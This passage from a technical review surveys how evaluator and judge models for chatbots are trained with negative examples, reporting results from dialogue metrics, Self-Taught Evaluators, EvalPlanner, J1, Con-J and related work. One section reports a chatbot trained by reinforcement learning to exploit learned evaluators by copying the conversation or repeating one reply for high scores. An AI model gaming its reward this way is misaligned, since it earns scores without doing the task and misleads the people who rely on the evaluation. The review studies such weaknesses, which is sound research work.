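| None but random replies | 89.3% | 77.8% | 0.865 | 0.674 |
| "Semi-hard": replies somewhat like the real reply | 89.3% | 79.1% | 0.881 | 0.672 |
| BM25: replies that a word-matching search finds for the conversation | 87.7% | 84.4% | 0.845 | 0.857 |
| Mask-and-fill | 88.3% | 87.5% | 0.869 | 0.856 |
| Key-sem | 89.3% | 87.0% | 0.864 | 0.842 |
| GPT-3 (PNEG) | – | – | 0.867 | 0.937 |
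| Human-written | 88.0% | 91.2% | 0.870 | 0.954 |

The adversarial test set is human-written in every row, so the gains from mask-and-fill and Key-sem show that training on one kind of adversarial reply improves accuracy on another. These two methods recover about 70% of the accuracy gain from training on human-written negatives. PNEG recovers more, but its prompts contain human-written examples from the same dataset, so its negatives partly match the test's style.

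Lee and colleagues ran a second test on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between people playing assigned characters. It has no human-written adversarial replies, so they added a line copied from the conversation to the candidate replies.

| Negatives in training | Random set | Adversarial set |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.815 | 0.316 |
| Semi-hard | 0.814 | 0.338 |
| BM25 | 0.718 | 0.637 |
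| GPT-3 (PNEG) | 0.774 | 0.684 |

The original table doesn't name its measure, but it is almost certainly R@1, which other tables in the paper with the same layout use. If so, one copied line displaced the real reply from first place in about half of all conversations, which means the model would have answered by repeating what someone had already said. PNEG's result here is better evidence of transfer than its result on DailyDialog++, because GPT-3's replies are not copied lines.

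The size of the collapse is less certain. Gupta and colleagues built a similar PersonaChat test, and their model trained on random negatives fell only from 0.914 to 0.820 in mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the real reply's rank). But they also report that this model ranked the real reply first in 90.5% of the harder cases, which would make the average at least 0.905, so the two figures can't both be right. Their accuracy figures don't have this problem.

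### Overlap in place of relevance

The shortcut is overlap in words or topic between a reply and its conversation. Lee and colleagues used a separate model that compares meanings to measure how similar replies in the training data were to their conversations. Real replies averaged 0.256 and random ones 0.078, so an evaluator can tell them apart quite well by similarity alone, and it learns to do this first for the reasons in the previous section. Adversarial replies averaged 0.242 when written by humans and 0.241 when written by GPT-3, so similarity hardly separates good replies from bad when the training data includes them.

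This may also explain why semi-hard negatives helped so little. They are chosen for their similarity to the real reply, but their similarity to the conversation was only 0.161, noticeably lower than that of real replies. BM25, which picks replies that share words with the conversation, helped a good deal. To break this shortcut, a negative's match with the good example on the feature the model relies on seems to matter more than whether it is "hard" in general.

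In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a chatbot to maximize the score from one evaluator at a time. One evaluator was the part of USR that judges whether a reply fits. Gupta and colleagues count USR among the evaluators trained on random negatives. With this evaluator, the chatbot learned to copy the conversation on two of the three datasets. On one of those two, plain copying scored 0.998 and human replies scored 0.928. USR's scores had agreed fairly well with human ratings when Mehri and Eskenazi tested it, but no chatbot had yet been trained to exploit it.

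The evaluators had weaknesses besides overlap. The chatbot trained against an evaluator called MAUDE gave the same reply to everything, including a question about what kind of car the other person had bought, and scored 0.985, compared with 0.898 for humans. Another evaluator, ATT, gave low scores to copied text but high ones to a string of exclamation marks and swear words, so removing one shortcut doesn't guarantee a sound judge.

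Training on hard negatives as well as random ones tended to lower accuracy on the random test set, though usually not by much. On DailyDialog++, the change ranged from +0.4 points (DEB) to −3.1 points (RUBER). On PersonaChat, PNEG lost about four points, which Lee and colleagues list as a limitation. Gupta and colleagues plausibly suggest that because similarity is a good guide on a random test set, a model that relies on it less loses an advantage.

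The gains were smaller on the more important task of scoring real chatbots. Gupta and colleagues compared their models' scores with 1,500 human ratings, mostly of chatbot replies. The correlation was 0.296 after training on random negatives, 0.348 with human-written ones and 0.382 with Key-sem. They suggest that people find it hard to invent the mistakes that chatbots make. A cruder method, which swaps names and numbers or negates sentences, did not improve accuracy on the adversarial test but still reached a correlation of 0.324. So the adversarial test detects the overlap shortcut well but is only a rough guide to how useful an evaluator will be. Developers still took up the idea, and *PoE* (2022) trains its evaluator on random replies, damaged copies of good replies and mask-and-fill negatives.

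### Do much stronger models still fall for it?

After training on random negatives, DEB rejected 45.6% of the adversarial replies in DailyDialog++. General chat models with no special training for the task mostly don't share this weakness, at least in this form. In *DRE*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave such models the dataset's relevant and adversarial replies. GPT-4 rejected 97.4% of the adversarial ones, and small models from the Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 families rejected 95% to 96%.

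GPT-4 made the opposite error, rejecting too many good replies. It accepted only 80.4% of the relevant replies, while a model with only 66 million parameters, trained on relevant and adversarial replies, accepted 91.8% and rejected 90.3% of the adversarial ones. The small model's overall accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 88.9% for GPT-4. Part of this gap may just reflect strictness, since a judge that rejects more replies overall will catch more bad ones but also reject more good ones. Zhao and colleagues think the large models struggle because a conversation allows so many different good replies.

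This comparison shows that a modern judge can already spot a reply that echoes the conversation but makes no sense. Random replies are even easier to spot, so a developer who trains the judge on them is teaching it something easier than what it can already do. The comparison doesn't show that irrelevant negatives are harmless for a strong judge, because nobody in it trained a strong model on random replies, and GPT-4 differs from DEB in size, pretraining data and training method.

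Recent judges still miss subtler faults. In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) had people mark the faults in 600 chatbot conversations in six languages, then tested judges including GPT-5 and o3. The judges were close to human level on false statements, repetition and unintelligible text. On missing empathy and missing common sense, even the best had an F1 score below 0.4. (F1 combines the share of real faults that a judge finds with the share of its reported faults that are real, and 1 is perfect.) These categories are partly a matter of taste, but the human annotators agreed with each other better than the best judge agreed with them. The test may understate the problem, because Mendonça and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to choose conversations with faults, which favours faults that a model can detect.

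Random replies are poor negatives for teaching an evaluator to judge qualities such as empathy, because the evaluator can reject them as off topic without considering empathy. A useful negative would be on topic and coherent but cold.

For a meta-judge, the complaint about salt in the sunlight example corresponds fairly directly to the random reply, and the invented error about a distance of 15 million kilometres corresponds to the adversarial one. A strong meta-judge might catch both before any training, as GPT-4 did with replies. Catching an invented error also requires comparing the judgment with the answer, which is a different skill from noticing that a reply doesn't follow. A developer could measure the effect of adding invented errors by training one meta-judge on judgments of other answers and another on a mix that includes invented errors, then testing both on errors invented by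 a different method. The dialogue researchers ran that experiment only with replies.

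## Which negatives make a better judge of answers?

Large language models can usually reject a random reply before any training as judges, but developers still need many bad answers to train them. Developers can ask a model for a bad answer, reuse a good answer to a different question, or collect wrong solutions to problems with known answers. A few experiments compare these options, but only for judges of answers, not meta-judges.

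### A good answer to a nearby question

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, set out to train a judge without any human preferences. They began with requests that people had typed into a chatbot and kept 20,582 that a model had classified as reasoning tasks. A language model called Mixtral then did three things with each request:

1. It answered the request. This became the chosen answer.
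2. It wrote a second request, closely related to the first but different in meaning.
3. It answered the second request as well as it could. This became the rejected answer to the first request.

If the first request is the question about sunlight, the second might be "How far is the Sun?", and the rejected answer would be the one that gives the distance.

A pair like this has a label but no reasoning for a judge to learn from, so Wang and colleagues had a model write 15 judgments of each pair. They kept one at random from those with the correct verdict, and dropped the pair if all 15 verdicts were wrong. They then trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct to reproduce the kept judgments, used the improved judge to write a new set, and trained the original Llama on that set. They did this five times.

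The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in percent. The last row is for a judge that went through four similar rounds with HelpSteer2, a collection of answers rated by people.

| Judge | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| After round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| After round 3 | 87.5 | 97.2 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 |
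| After round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Human-rated pairs, round 4 | 87.0 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 |

The gain on Chat Hard is about 115 of its 456 pairs. The drop on Chat is about four of 358, too few to mean much. Llama already scored close to the maximum on Chat, so a developer who looked only at that category would have concluded that the training did nothing.

The Reasoning score peaked in round 3 and ended only 2.5 points above where it started, even though every training request was a reasoning task. One likely explanation is that the rejected answers seldom contained bad reasoning. They were good answers to the wrong question, so the judge got a lot of practice at checking whether an answer matched the request and little at finding bugs or calculation errors.

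The filter removes every bad judgment, so the judge learns only from good ones. A rejected answer affects what the judge learns through the judgment it elicits. Rejecting the distance answer requires working out what the question asked for and noticing that the answer gives something else, while the pasta recipe can be rejected simply for being off topic.

### What the filter removes

Suppose that a judge reaches the right verdict on a pair with probability p, and that its 15 attempts are independent. The pair then stays in the training set with probability

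1 − (1 − p)^15.

That is practically 100% when p is one half, 79% when p is 10%, and 14% when p is 1%. So the filter mostly removes pairs that the judge gets wrong almost every time. Some of these are mislabeled, and removing them helps the judge, but others are correctly labeled and are the hardest pairs in the collection. The filter doesn't distinguish between these two groups, and it never removes a pair for being too easy.

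The related-question recipe therefore produces fairly hard negatives but then discards the hardest ones. It keeps more of these in later rounds as the judge improves, which Wang and colleagues describe as "a kind of automatic curriculum".

One success in 15 is also a low requirement, and a lucky guess can meet it. A training pair in the same paper shows what can pass. The request is for the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000, and both answers use the same formula to get 35%. The judgment gives one answer 24 points out of 25 and the other 23, on the grounds that the second calls the formula a "percentage calculation", which is less precise. Most readers would call this a tie, so training on it teaches the judge to invent a reason for a preference when there isn't one.

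### Asking for a bad answer instead

In the comparison most relevant to difficulty, Wang and colleagues kept the same requests but asked the model directly for a bad answer, without going through a related question. The resulting judge scored 80.7 on RewardBench, compared with 83.8 for the related-question method after the same amount of training.

People understandably cite this result in favour of hard negatives, since the harder negatives gave the better judge. A model trying to write a bad answer will probably make the faults obvious, for example by being vague, rude or very brief. A good answer to a similar question has none of these faults, so a judge has to read the request to reject it.

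The easier negatives did well too, though. Llama started at 75.4, and training on the requested bad answers raised its score by 5.3 points, a bit under two thirds of the 8.4-point gain from the related-question answers. Nobody trained a judge on answers to unrelated questions, so the comparison doesn't include irrelevant negatives.

It is also far from clear that difficulty explains the remaining three points. The comparison doesn't include how often the untrained judge already got each kind of pair right, so "harder" is a guess based on how the answers were made. The kind of fault changed along with the difficulty, and RewardBench favours one kind. In some of its Chat Hard pairs, the rejected reply suits a neighbouring request, as it does in the pairs the related-question recipe produces, so a judge trained on that recipe has practised on similar pairs. The two recipes may also differ in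 how many pairs get through the filter and in how many labels are wrong, since a model trained to be helpful may write a decent answer even when asked for a bad one.

In another experiment in the paper, Llama wrote the first-round judgments instead of Mixtral, with Mixtral's answers unchanged, and the score fell from 83.9 to 80.0. This change had nothing to do with the negatives, yet it lowered the score more than switching to easier negatives did.

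The choice of requests mattered even more on Chat Hard. Wang and colleagues also applied their approach to coding requests from the same source. The judge trained on those scored 55.9 on Chat Hard, lower than Llama's score before any training, while the judge trained on reasoning requests scored 70.6. This suggests that training on answers to related questions does not always teach a judge to check relevance.

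The comparison is decent evidence that the way a developer makes negatives affects the judge. It is weak evidence that difficulty is the reason.

### The same pairs in later judges

Researchers at Meta reused these pairs to train two later judges that reason at more length. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, EvalPlanner, which was trained to write an evaluation plan for the request, carry it out on two answers, and then give a verdict. Its training data combined about 17,600 pairs from Wang and colleagues with about 4,100 on competition mathematics. For the mathematics pairs, Mixtral attempted each problem several times, and an attempt with the right final answer was chosen over one with a wrong final answer.

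These mathematics negatives are closer to the wrong-speed answer than to the distance answer. Both attempts address the right problem, usually in a similar style, so the judge has to work out which one is wrong.

Most of EvalPlanner's ablations, which are experiments that change one part of a method at a time, concern the plans and the training. One compares the two sources of pairs, with 2,500 requests from each:

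| Training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-70B) | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Chat requests, answers to related questions | 98.3 | 82.9 | 91.7 | 89.3 |
| Mathematics, wrong solutions | 98.6 | 79.8 | 90.1 | 93.4 |

The two sources have almost identical averages across the four categories, 90.6 and 90.5, but each did best on the category most like it. This fits better with the idea that a judge learns to find the kinds of fault it has seen than with the idea that all negatives lie on one scale from easy to hard and harder ones train a better judge. The sources differ in their requests as well as their negatives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

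Training on wrong mathematics solutions raised the Chat Hard score by almost ten points, even though the training included no chat requests. Wang and colleagues had earlier tried something similar with school mathematics, and their Chat Hard score barely changed (58.9 before training, 58.8 after). The later judge started from a stronger model, and its training also used pairs of judgments, one with the right verdict and one with the wrong one. Either could explain the different results.

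Saha and colleagues also tested a later version of the Self-Taught Evaluator, built on Llama-3.1-70B, on newer benchmarks. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small changes in content and resists a polished style, the trained model scored 73.6, compared with 64.9 for the untrained model. JudgeBench pairs right and wrong answers to difficult questions and counts a verdict only if the judge reaches it with the answers in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. The trained model scored 48.3 on it and the untrained model 50.3, a negligible difference of seven of the 350 pairs. But the same training had raised the score on RewardBench from 84.0 to 90.0. Learning to reject an answer to a similar question seems not to have improved the model's ability to tell which of two attempts at a hard problem is right.

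The second judge, J1, makes it hard to blame only the negatives. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained it on the same set of about 22,000 pairs as EvalPlanner, but with GRPO instead of DPO and a reward for each correct verdict.

| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 69.5 | 32.3 |
| EvalPlanner, 8B | 83.0 | 30.2 |
| J1, 8B | 85.7 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained | 85.4 | 48.6 |
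| EvalPlanner, 70B | 93.8 | 56.6 |
| J1, 70B | 93.3 | 60.0 |

The small EvalPlanner gained 13.5 points on RewardBench and none on JudgeBench. J1 was trained on the same pairs and gained almost ten points on JudgeBench. So the pairs contained the information needed for that gain, but EvalPlanner's training method did not make use of it.

J1's ablations vary the reward, the prompt, the order of the two answers, and whether the judge sees both answers at once, but not the negatives. Showing each pair in both orders, and rewarding the small judge only when both verdicts were right, raised its JudgeBench score from 36.6 to 45.4. That 8.8-point gain is nearly three times the gap between the two methods of producing bad answers, though the comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ.

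### Choosing the pairs a judge gets wrong

A developer can also select hard negatives without changing them. Huang, He and colleagues (2025) did this in *Think-J* for the first stage of training a judge based on Llama-3-8B. They drew 1,000 pairs at random from a carefully checked collection, and another 1,000 that the untrained Llama had judged wrongly. The judge scored 68.8 on RewardBench before training, 75.4 after training on the random pairs, and 76.1 after training on the misjudged pairs.

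This is closer to a fair test than anything above, because the number of pairs, the model and the training were the same. Difficulty changed the score by 0.7 points. The source of the pairs mattered ten times as much. Training on 1,000 random pairs from Chatbot Arena, a noisier collection of user votes, gave a score of 68.3, slightly worse than no training.

But the random set also contained some hard pairs. When Huang and colleagues filtered 10,000 pairs for a related dataset, judges failed at least once in three attempts on 1,496 of them. If the same rate holds here, about 150 of the 1,000 random pairs were hard. The dialogue evaluator DEB improved a great deal when only 1% of its negatives were adversarial, so 15% could well be enough. The small gap might mean that difficulty hardly matters, or it might equally mean that a judge needs some hard pairs but not many.

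Selecting pairs that a judge gets wrong is also likely to pick up pairs with wrong labels. In the same filtering, an accuracy check removed another 163 of the 870 hard pairs left after near-duplicates were dropped, or almost one in five.

### Weighting the pairs instead

In *JURIST*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept all their training data and let the training procedure determine how much weight to give each part. Their judge is a small model (1.7 billion parameters) that compares two programs written for the same problem and predicts which one is correct. The labels come from unit tests, which are small programs that check the output.

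The data came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with release dates. Qin and colleagues trained the judge on older problems and tested it on 131 newer ones. The older problems were easier, and their solutions came from weaker models. The researchers also had a small set closer to the test data, with harder, more recent problems and solutions from stronger models. They call this a meta set, a term unrelated to meta-judges.

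They divided the older problems into six groups, by difficulty and by the website that had published them, and gave each group a weight. The judge took a training step on the weighted data. The procedure then checked how that step had changed the judge's loss on the small set and adjusted the weights to lower it. Qin and colleagues show that each adjustment is proportional to a product:

change in weight ∝ learning signal × alignment.

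Alignment is positive if learning from the sample also helps on the small set, and negative if it hurts. Under GRPO the learning signal is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the judge's chance of a correct verdict. The square root comes from dividing by the spread of the rewards. A pair that the judge always gets right has no signal, so its weight doesn't change, however relevant it is. In the middle of training, the weights were rising for about 60% of the medium and hard problems and 45% of the easy ones.

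The table gives the share of hard test problems for which the judge picked a working program. Picking at random would give 54.9%. A perfect judge would reach 75.4%, because some problems had no working program to pick.

| Training data | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|
| Older problems, equal weights | 69.0% |
| Older problems, learned weights | 71.6% |
| Older problems and the small set together | 67.7% |
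| Older problems, filtered to resemble the small set | 66.9% |
| Small set only | 66.7% |

Adding harder data didn't help, and filtering out easier data, which removed more than half of the older problems, made the judge worse. Only the learned weights improved on the plain version.

The gain is small in absolute terms. The percentages imply that the test has 61 hard problems, so 2.6 points is between one and two problems. The difference is statistically significant across ten runs (p = 0.008), but those runs repeated only the test, not the training, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the model were trained again. Learned weights also matched or beat equal weights under three other training methods, which is some evidence in their favor.

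*JURIST* is about hard problems more than hard negatives. A very hard programming problem can have an easy negative, such as a rejected solution that doesn't run, and hard negatives also occur on easy problems, when a solution fails only on a single unusual input. The small set also differed from the older data in its topics and in the models that wrote its solutions, so the weights were correcting for several differences at once.

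### Near misses and nonsense

The experiments so far never tried plainly irrelevant answers. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, did, although their models are not judges in the usual sense. They made two versions of one language model, Mistral-7B. They trained one to produce correct answers to school science questions and the other to produce wrong answers. To choose among the options of a new question, they scored each one by

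score = log P(option | model of correct answers) − log P(option | model of wrong answers),

and took the highest. The pair of models writes no reasoning and gives no verdict on an answer as a whole. But it does rank answers, and it let Hamdan and Yuret change the wrong answers while leaving everything else as it was.

They used three kinds of wrong answer. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", where the correct option is table salt, the three were:

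- "salt water", a wrong option from the same question;
- "reduce the energy requirements", a wrong option from another science question;
- "is playing the piano", a wrong answer from an unrelated test about everyday activities.

Mistral initially answered 60% of the test questions correctly, and 66% after training on correct answers alone. Adding the second model raised this to 81%, a gain of about 15 points, when that model had learned from wrong options to the same questions. The gain was only about four points, to about 70%, when it had learned from options in the unrelated test, which made no sense as answers. Options from other science questions gave results in between.

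Part of that advantage may come from the test itself. Its wrong options were also near misses, so the model of wrong answers had trained on the same kind of option. It might even have learned how writers of science tests phrase wrong options, which requires no knowledge of science. But the options borrowed from other questions were written in the same style by the same kind of people, and they worked less well because they had no connection to the question. This suggests that phrasing isn't the full explanation.

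Hamdan and Yuret also found that training on correct answers made correct answers more likely but hardly lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones. Training on wrong answers separated the two sharply and quickly, with an increase from 64 wrong answers to 128 adding almost 15 points. They argue that so few examples can't have taught the model much science, so it must have already learned most of the answers. If this is right, training on plausible wrong answers helps the model use a distinction it could already make. The same could be true of a judge built from a strong language model, though nobody has tested a judge this way.

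### A fairer test of difficulty

Two recent experiments on other kinds of model come closer to isolating difficulty. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) studies models that turn a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with the same opinion end up close together. For each of 2,000 texts, a language model wrote an easy and a hard version of both the matching text and the opposing one. A hard negative expressed the opposite opinion in nearly the same words, with a word overlap of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for an easy negative. Changing only the negative from easy to hard raised accuracy on hard items from 74.1% to 79.9%, averaged over five training runs.

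*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) trained a model to fill gaps in code, using wrong completions sorted by how often they fooled a panel of three judges. The easy, medium and hard sets each had 5,000 completions, matched by programming language and type of error. The model filled 32.7% of gaps exactly right with the easy set, 37.4% with the medium set and 37.7% with the hard set, so nearly all the benefit came from moving from easy to medium. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also compared sets of 5,000, but found that easy pairs were better for training a model to answer.

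For a judge of answers, a similar experiment could start with 2,500 questions like the one about sunlight, each with one good answer. Every question would get four rejected answers: one to an unrelated question, one that a model wrote to be bad, one to a related question, and a copy of the good answer with an error in it. The developer would train one judge on each kind and a fifth on an even mix. Several things would have to stay the same:

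- **The questions and the good answers.** Switching from reasoning to coding requests moved Chat Hard by almost 15 points in the Self-Taught Evaluator.
- **The writer of the judgments and the training method.** Each of these has moved scores by more than the choice of negatives did.
- **The surviving pairs.** If a filter drops a question for one judge, the others should lose it too. Otherwise the judge with the hardest negatives ends up with the fewest examples.
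- **The length and style of the rejected answers**, as far as possible. A judge that can spot the rejected answer by its length has no need to evaluate it.

Editing the good answer is a convenient way to keep the style constant. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this to train a reward model for mathematics. A language model turns a correct solution into one with a wrong final answer, and a program confirms that the answer is wrong. In the paper's test, however, the program failed to recognise 204 of 549 correct solutions, mostly because it couldn't read an unusual format. A solution that is still correct could therefore be accepted as a negative, so someone should check a sample by hand.

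The developer would also need to measure how difficult each kind of pair is before training, by recording how often the untrained judge picks the good answer.

Even then, the four kinds of rejected answer would differ in what is wrong with them as well as in how hard they are to reject. To separate the two, the developer could take a single fault and vary how easy it is to notice. In the sunlight example, a missing zero in the final answer ("50 seconds") is easy to notice, while one in the speed of light is much harder if the final answer is right. The developer could train one judge on each version. If the judge trained on the harder version does better on new questions, with faults that neither judge has seen, difficulty is the likely cause. If it does better only when the fault is a hard-to-notice missing zero, it has learned to look for missing zeros.

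## What serves as a negative when the thing judged is a judgment?

A developer who wants a bad answer to the sunlight question can take one from another question or delete a zero from a number in a good one. Bad judgments are harder to get, because a judgment is bad only as an assessment of a particular answer. Someone has to decide that it is bad, and that is the task the meta-judge is supposed to learn.

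Developers have avoided this problem by sorting judgments by verdict, letting a model compare its own judgments, paying experts to grade them, and comparing a judge's reasons with an expert's. None of these methods relies on judgments of some other answer, so a model gains little by checking which answer a judgment is about. Some other feature may still reveal which judgment is bad, such as who wrote it or what score it awards.

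Most of the experiments below train a judge to write judgments like the good ones. Only Shao and colleagues also train a meta-judge, in DeepSeekMath-V2.

### Sorting judgments by their verdicts

The easiest method starts from pairs of answers already labeled with the one people preferred. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, used it to train a judge called Con-J, built on the small model Qwen2-7B. Before this training, the model writes eight judgments of each pair. Judgments that pick the preferred answer are labeled chosen, and those that pick the other answer or state no choice are labeled rejected. The model then trains with DPO on pairs of chosen and rejected judgments.

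Sometimes the model picks the same answer in all eight judgments, so there is no correct judgment to pair with an incorrect one. To get a pair for any question, Ye and colleagues also tell the model which answer to favour and ask for a judgment that supports it, once with the correct answer and once with the wrong one.

A judgment that never states a choice is an easy negative, since a rule that looks for a verdict would catch it. The other negatives are harder because the positive and negative judgments come from the same model and discuss the same two answers. They differ mainly in which answer they choose, so a model needs some idea of which answer is better to tell which judgment is better.

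The table gives the judge's accuracy, in percent, on three private collections of human preferences.

| Version of Con-J | Creative writing | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Trained on good judgments only | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Trained on pairs, without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Trained on pairs, with hints | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |

Good judgments alone added a point or two, and nearly all of the gain came from the bad ones. Ye and colleagues' explanation is that "answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" is a good judgment of one pair and a bad judgment of another. A model trained only on good judgments can learn the phrasing they share without learning when it applies. But the Self-Taught Evaluator, which started from a model ten times as large, improved a great deal from good judgments alone, so bad judgments are not always needed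 for a large gain.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, sorted judgments by verdict on a much larger scale. They trained on 680,000 pairs of three kinds:

- **Reasoning and verdict (70%).** Llama-3.1-70B wrote 20 judgments of each item, and a judgment with the correct verdict was paired with one that had the wrong verdict.
- **Verdict only (15%).** These are the same pairs with the reasoning cut out. A judgment can run to hundreds of tokens of which only a few state the verdict, so training on the whole text spreads the push thinly.
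- **Deduction (15%).** The task runs backwards. The model reads a correct judgment and tries to reproduce the answers it describes. The chosen text is the original answers, and the rejected text is an attempt by the smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

The smallest judge averaged 71.3% across seven benchmarks of paired answers before training and 80.9% after training on all three kinds of pairs. Without the verdict-only pairs, it reached 76.3%, so a small part of the data that contains no reasoning accounted for 4.6 points. Leaving out the deduction pairs lowered the score by only 0.6 points. This may be because the rejected text in those pairs always comes from the same small model, which could let the judge reject it by its style.

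### Easier and harder bad judgments

Wang, Xu and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the rejected judgments, so their experiment comes closest to addressing the worry about easy negatives when the negatives are judgments. They built two training sets, both with good judgments from Llama-3.1-70B. The bad judgments came from the same 70B model in the "hard" set and from Llama-3.1-8B in the "easy" set. They trained one 8B judge on each set.

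| Measure | Hard set | Easy set |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs of answers | 78.83% | 77.56% |
| Same verdict when the answers swap places | 85.94% | 80.70% |
| Correlation with reference ratings | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy on yes-or-no questions | 85.48% | 84.54% |

The judge trained on the hard set did better on every measure, but mostly by about a point, a difference that another training run might change. The gap in consistency was larger, at five points. A judge that changes its verdict when the answers swap places is responding to their order, so the harder pairs seem to have made the judge less sensitive to order.

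"Easy" here means that a weaker model wrote the judgment. A wrong judgment by the 8B model still discusses the answers being judged, so the experiment doesn't test irrelevant negatives. But the easy set probably contained a shortcut, because different models wrote the two judgments in each pair. The judge could learn to make text in the larger Llama's style more probable and text in the smaller one's style less probable, without looking at the answers. The judge also probably began training as the same 8B model that wrote the easy negatives, in which case it partly learned to avoid its own style.

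Even so, the easy set produced most of the gain that the hard set did. It raised the score by about 6.3 points over the untrained 71.3%, compared with about 7.5 for the hard set. The comparison with the untrained score is rough because the experiment dates from an earlier stage of the project.

The experiment tested both models as judges of answers, but it did not test whether either could tell a good judgment from a bad one. The two training sets have the right format for studying this. A developer could train one meta-judge on each set and test both on judgments by a third author.

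### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Sorting judgments by verdict can reward bad reasoning over good, even when the negatives are harder. In the sunlight example, the judgment that complains about the Earth's elliptical orbit is chosen because it awards half a mark, which is the right verdict. The rejected judgment paired with it might notice that the speed of light is missing a zero but award no marks, which is too harsh. Training on this pair makes the judge more likely to complain about the orbit and less likely to notice the missing zero.

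How often this happens depends on how hard the answers are to judge. Suppose that a judge comparing two answers finds the real error with probability q and then always gives the right verdict. Otherwise it guesses, and it is right half the time. Among the judgments with the right verdict, the share that missed the error is

((1 − q) / 2) / (q + (1 − q) / 2) = (1 − q) / (1 + q).

If a judge finds the error in an answer 90% of the time and guesses at even odds otherwise, about 5% of the judgments labeled "good" for their correct verdicts are lucky guesses. That share rises to a third if the judge finds the error 50% of the time, and to two thirds at 20%. The verdict is therefore a decent proxy for the quality of the reasoning when errors are easy to find, but becomes a poor one as they get harder. A developer who uses harder answers to get harder negatives also gets worse positives, because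 more of them are lucky guesses.

Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the reasoning of five versions of their judge, Con-J, trained on between 2,000 and 50,000 pairs. With more training, the judge's reasons became more accurate but agreed less with its verdicts. Ye and colleagues suspect that this is because the labels concern only the verdict.

In one Con-J case, soldiers building a 2,000-metre line average 350 metres a day for three days, and the question asks for the daily average over the remaining two. The correct answer is (2,000 − 1,050) / 2 = 475 metres. One of the two candidate answers is 475, and the other is 700 because of a subtraction error. Con-J correctly picked 475, but its reasoning called the answer of 700 "straightforward and accurate" and mentioned no mistake in it.

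There is also evidence that verdict labels work reasonably well. The accuracy of Con-J's reasons rose with training. When GPT-4 broke the critiques of Wang, Xu and colleagues' largest judge into small factual claims, 93% of the claims proved accurate, compared with 78% for a version of the Self-Taught Evaluator. The comparison left out the untrained model, so it doesn't show that training on the pairs made the critiques accurate.

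Writing reasons also seems to protect a judge from shortcuts in the answers, even when nobody grades the reasons. Ye and colleagues took mathematics answers and rewrote a share of the training pairs so that correct answers sounded conversational and incorrect ones formal. When every training pair had this pattern, all their models scored over 99% on the training data. They then tested the models on pairs with the pattern reversed. When more than a fifth of the training data had the original pattern, a version of Con-J that gave only verdicts did significantly worse on this test than the version that wrote reasons first.

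Stronger models than Con-J also give right verdicts for wrong reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with comparisons in which human experts had explained their preferences. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, and the researchers kept the examples with three to seven points. They then asked 19 models to judge the same answers and list their reasons. Another model matched each judge's reasons to the expert's points, counting each reason towards at most one point. Even the best judges named only around 40% of the experts' points.

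In one example, a user wants short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The expert prefers the second of two sets because the first omits the game's name, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, but faults the second for not mentioning playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also choose the second set. o3's explanation includes three of the expert's four points, while o3-mini's includes none of them and instead cites the set's emoji and a heading that says "Under 100 Characters", which o3-mini accepted without counting.

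The measure is harsh because a true and important reason gets no credit if the expert didn't write it down. Part of the missing 60% may be a difference in taste. The comparison between models is more reliable because they were scored against the same lists. o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but it named almost 50% fewer of the experts' points. The paper calls this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually describes a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. A judge that habitually favored tidy headings would produce the same result without any pretense.

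### A model that compares its own judgments

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* trains a judge without labels. A version of Llama-3-8B writes seven answers to each prompt and 11 judgments of each answer, and every judgment ends in a score out of 5. For each prompt, the method trains the judge using only the answer whose 11 scores vary most, because the judge is least certain about that answer.

The same model, now acting as meta-judge, compares every pair of judgments of that answer in both orders, so eleven judgments make 55 pairs and 110 comparisons. Models often favour whichever text comes first, so a win from the favoured position counts for less. If the judgment shown first wins 60% of the time, a win counts 0.4 for a judgment shown first and 0.6 for one shown second.

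The weighted results then give each judgment an Elo rating, a kind of score best known from chess. The method looks for the ratings that make the results most probable, given that

P(judgment m beats judgment n) = σ(rating of m − rating of n).

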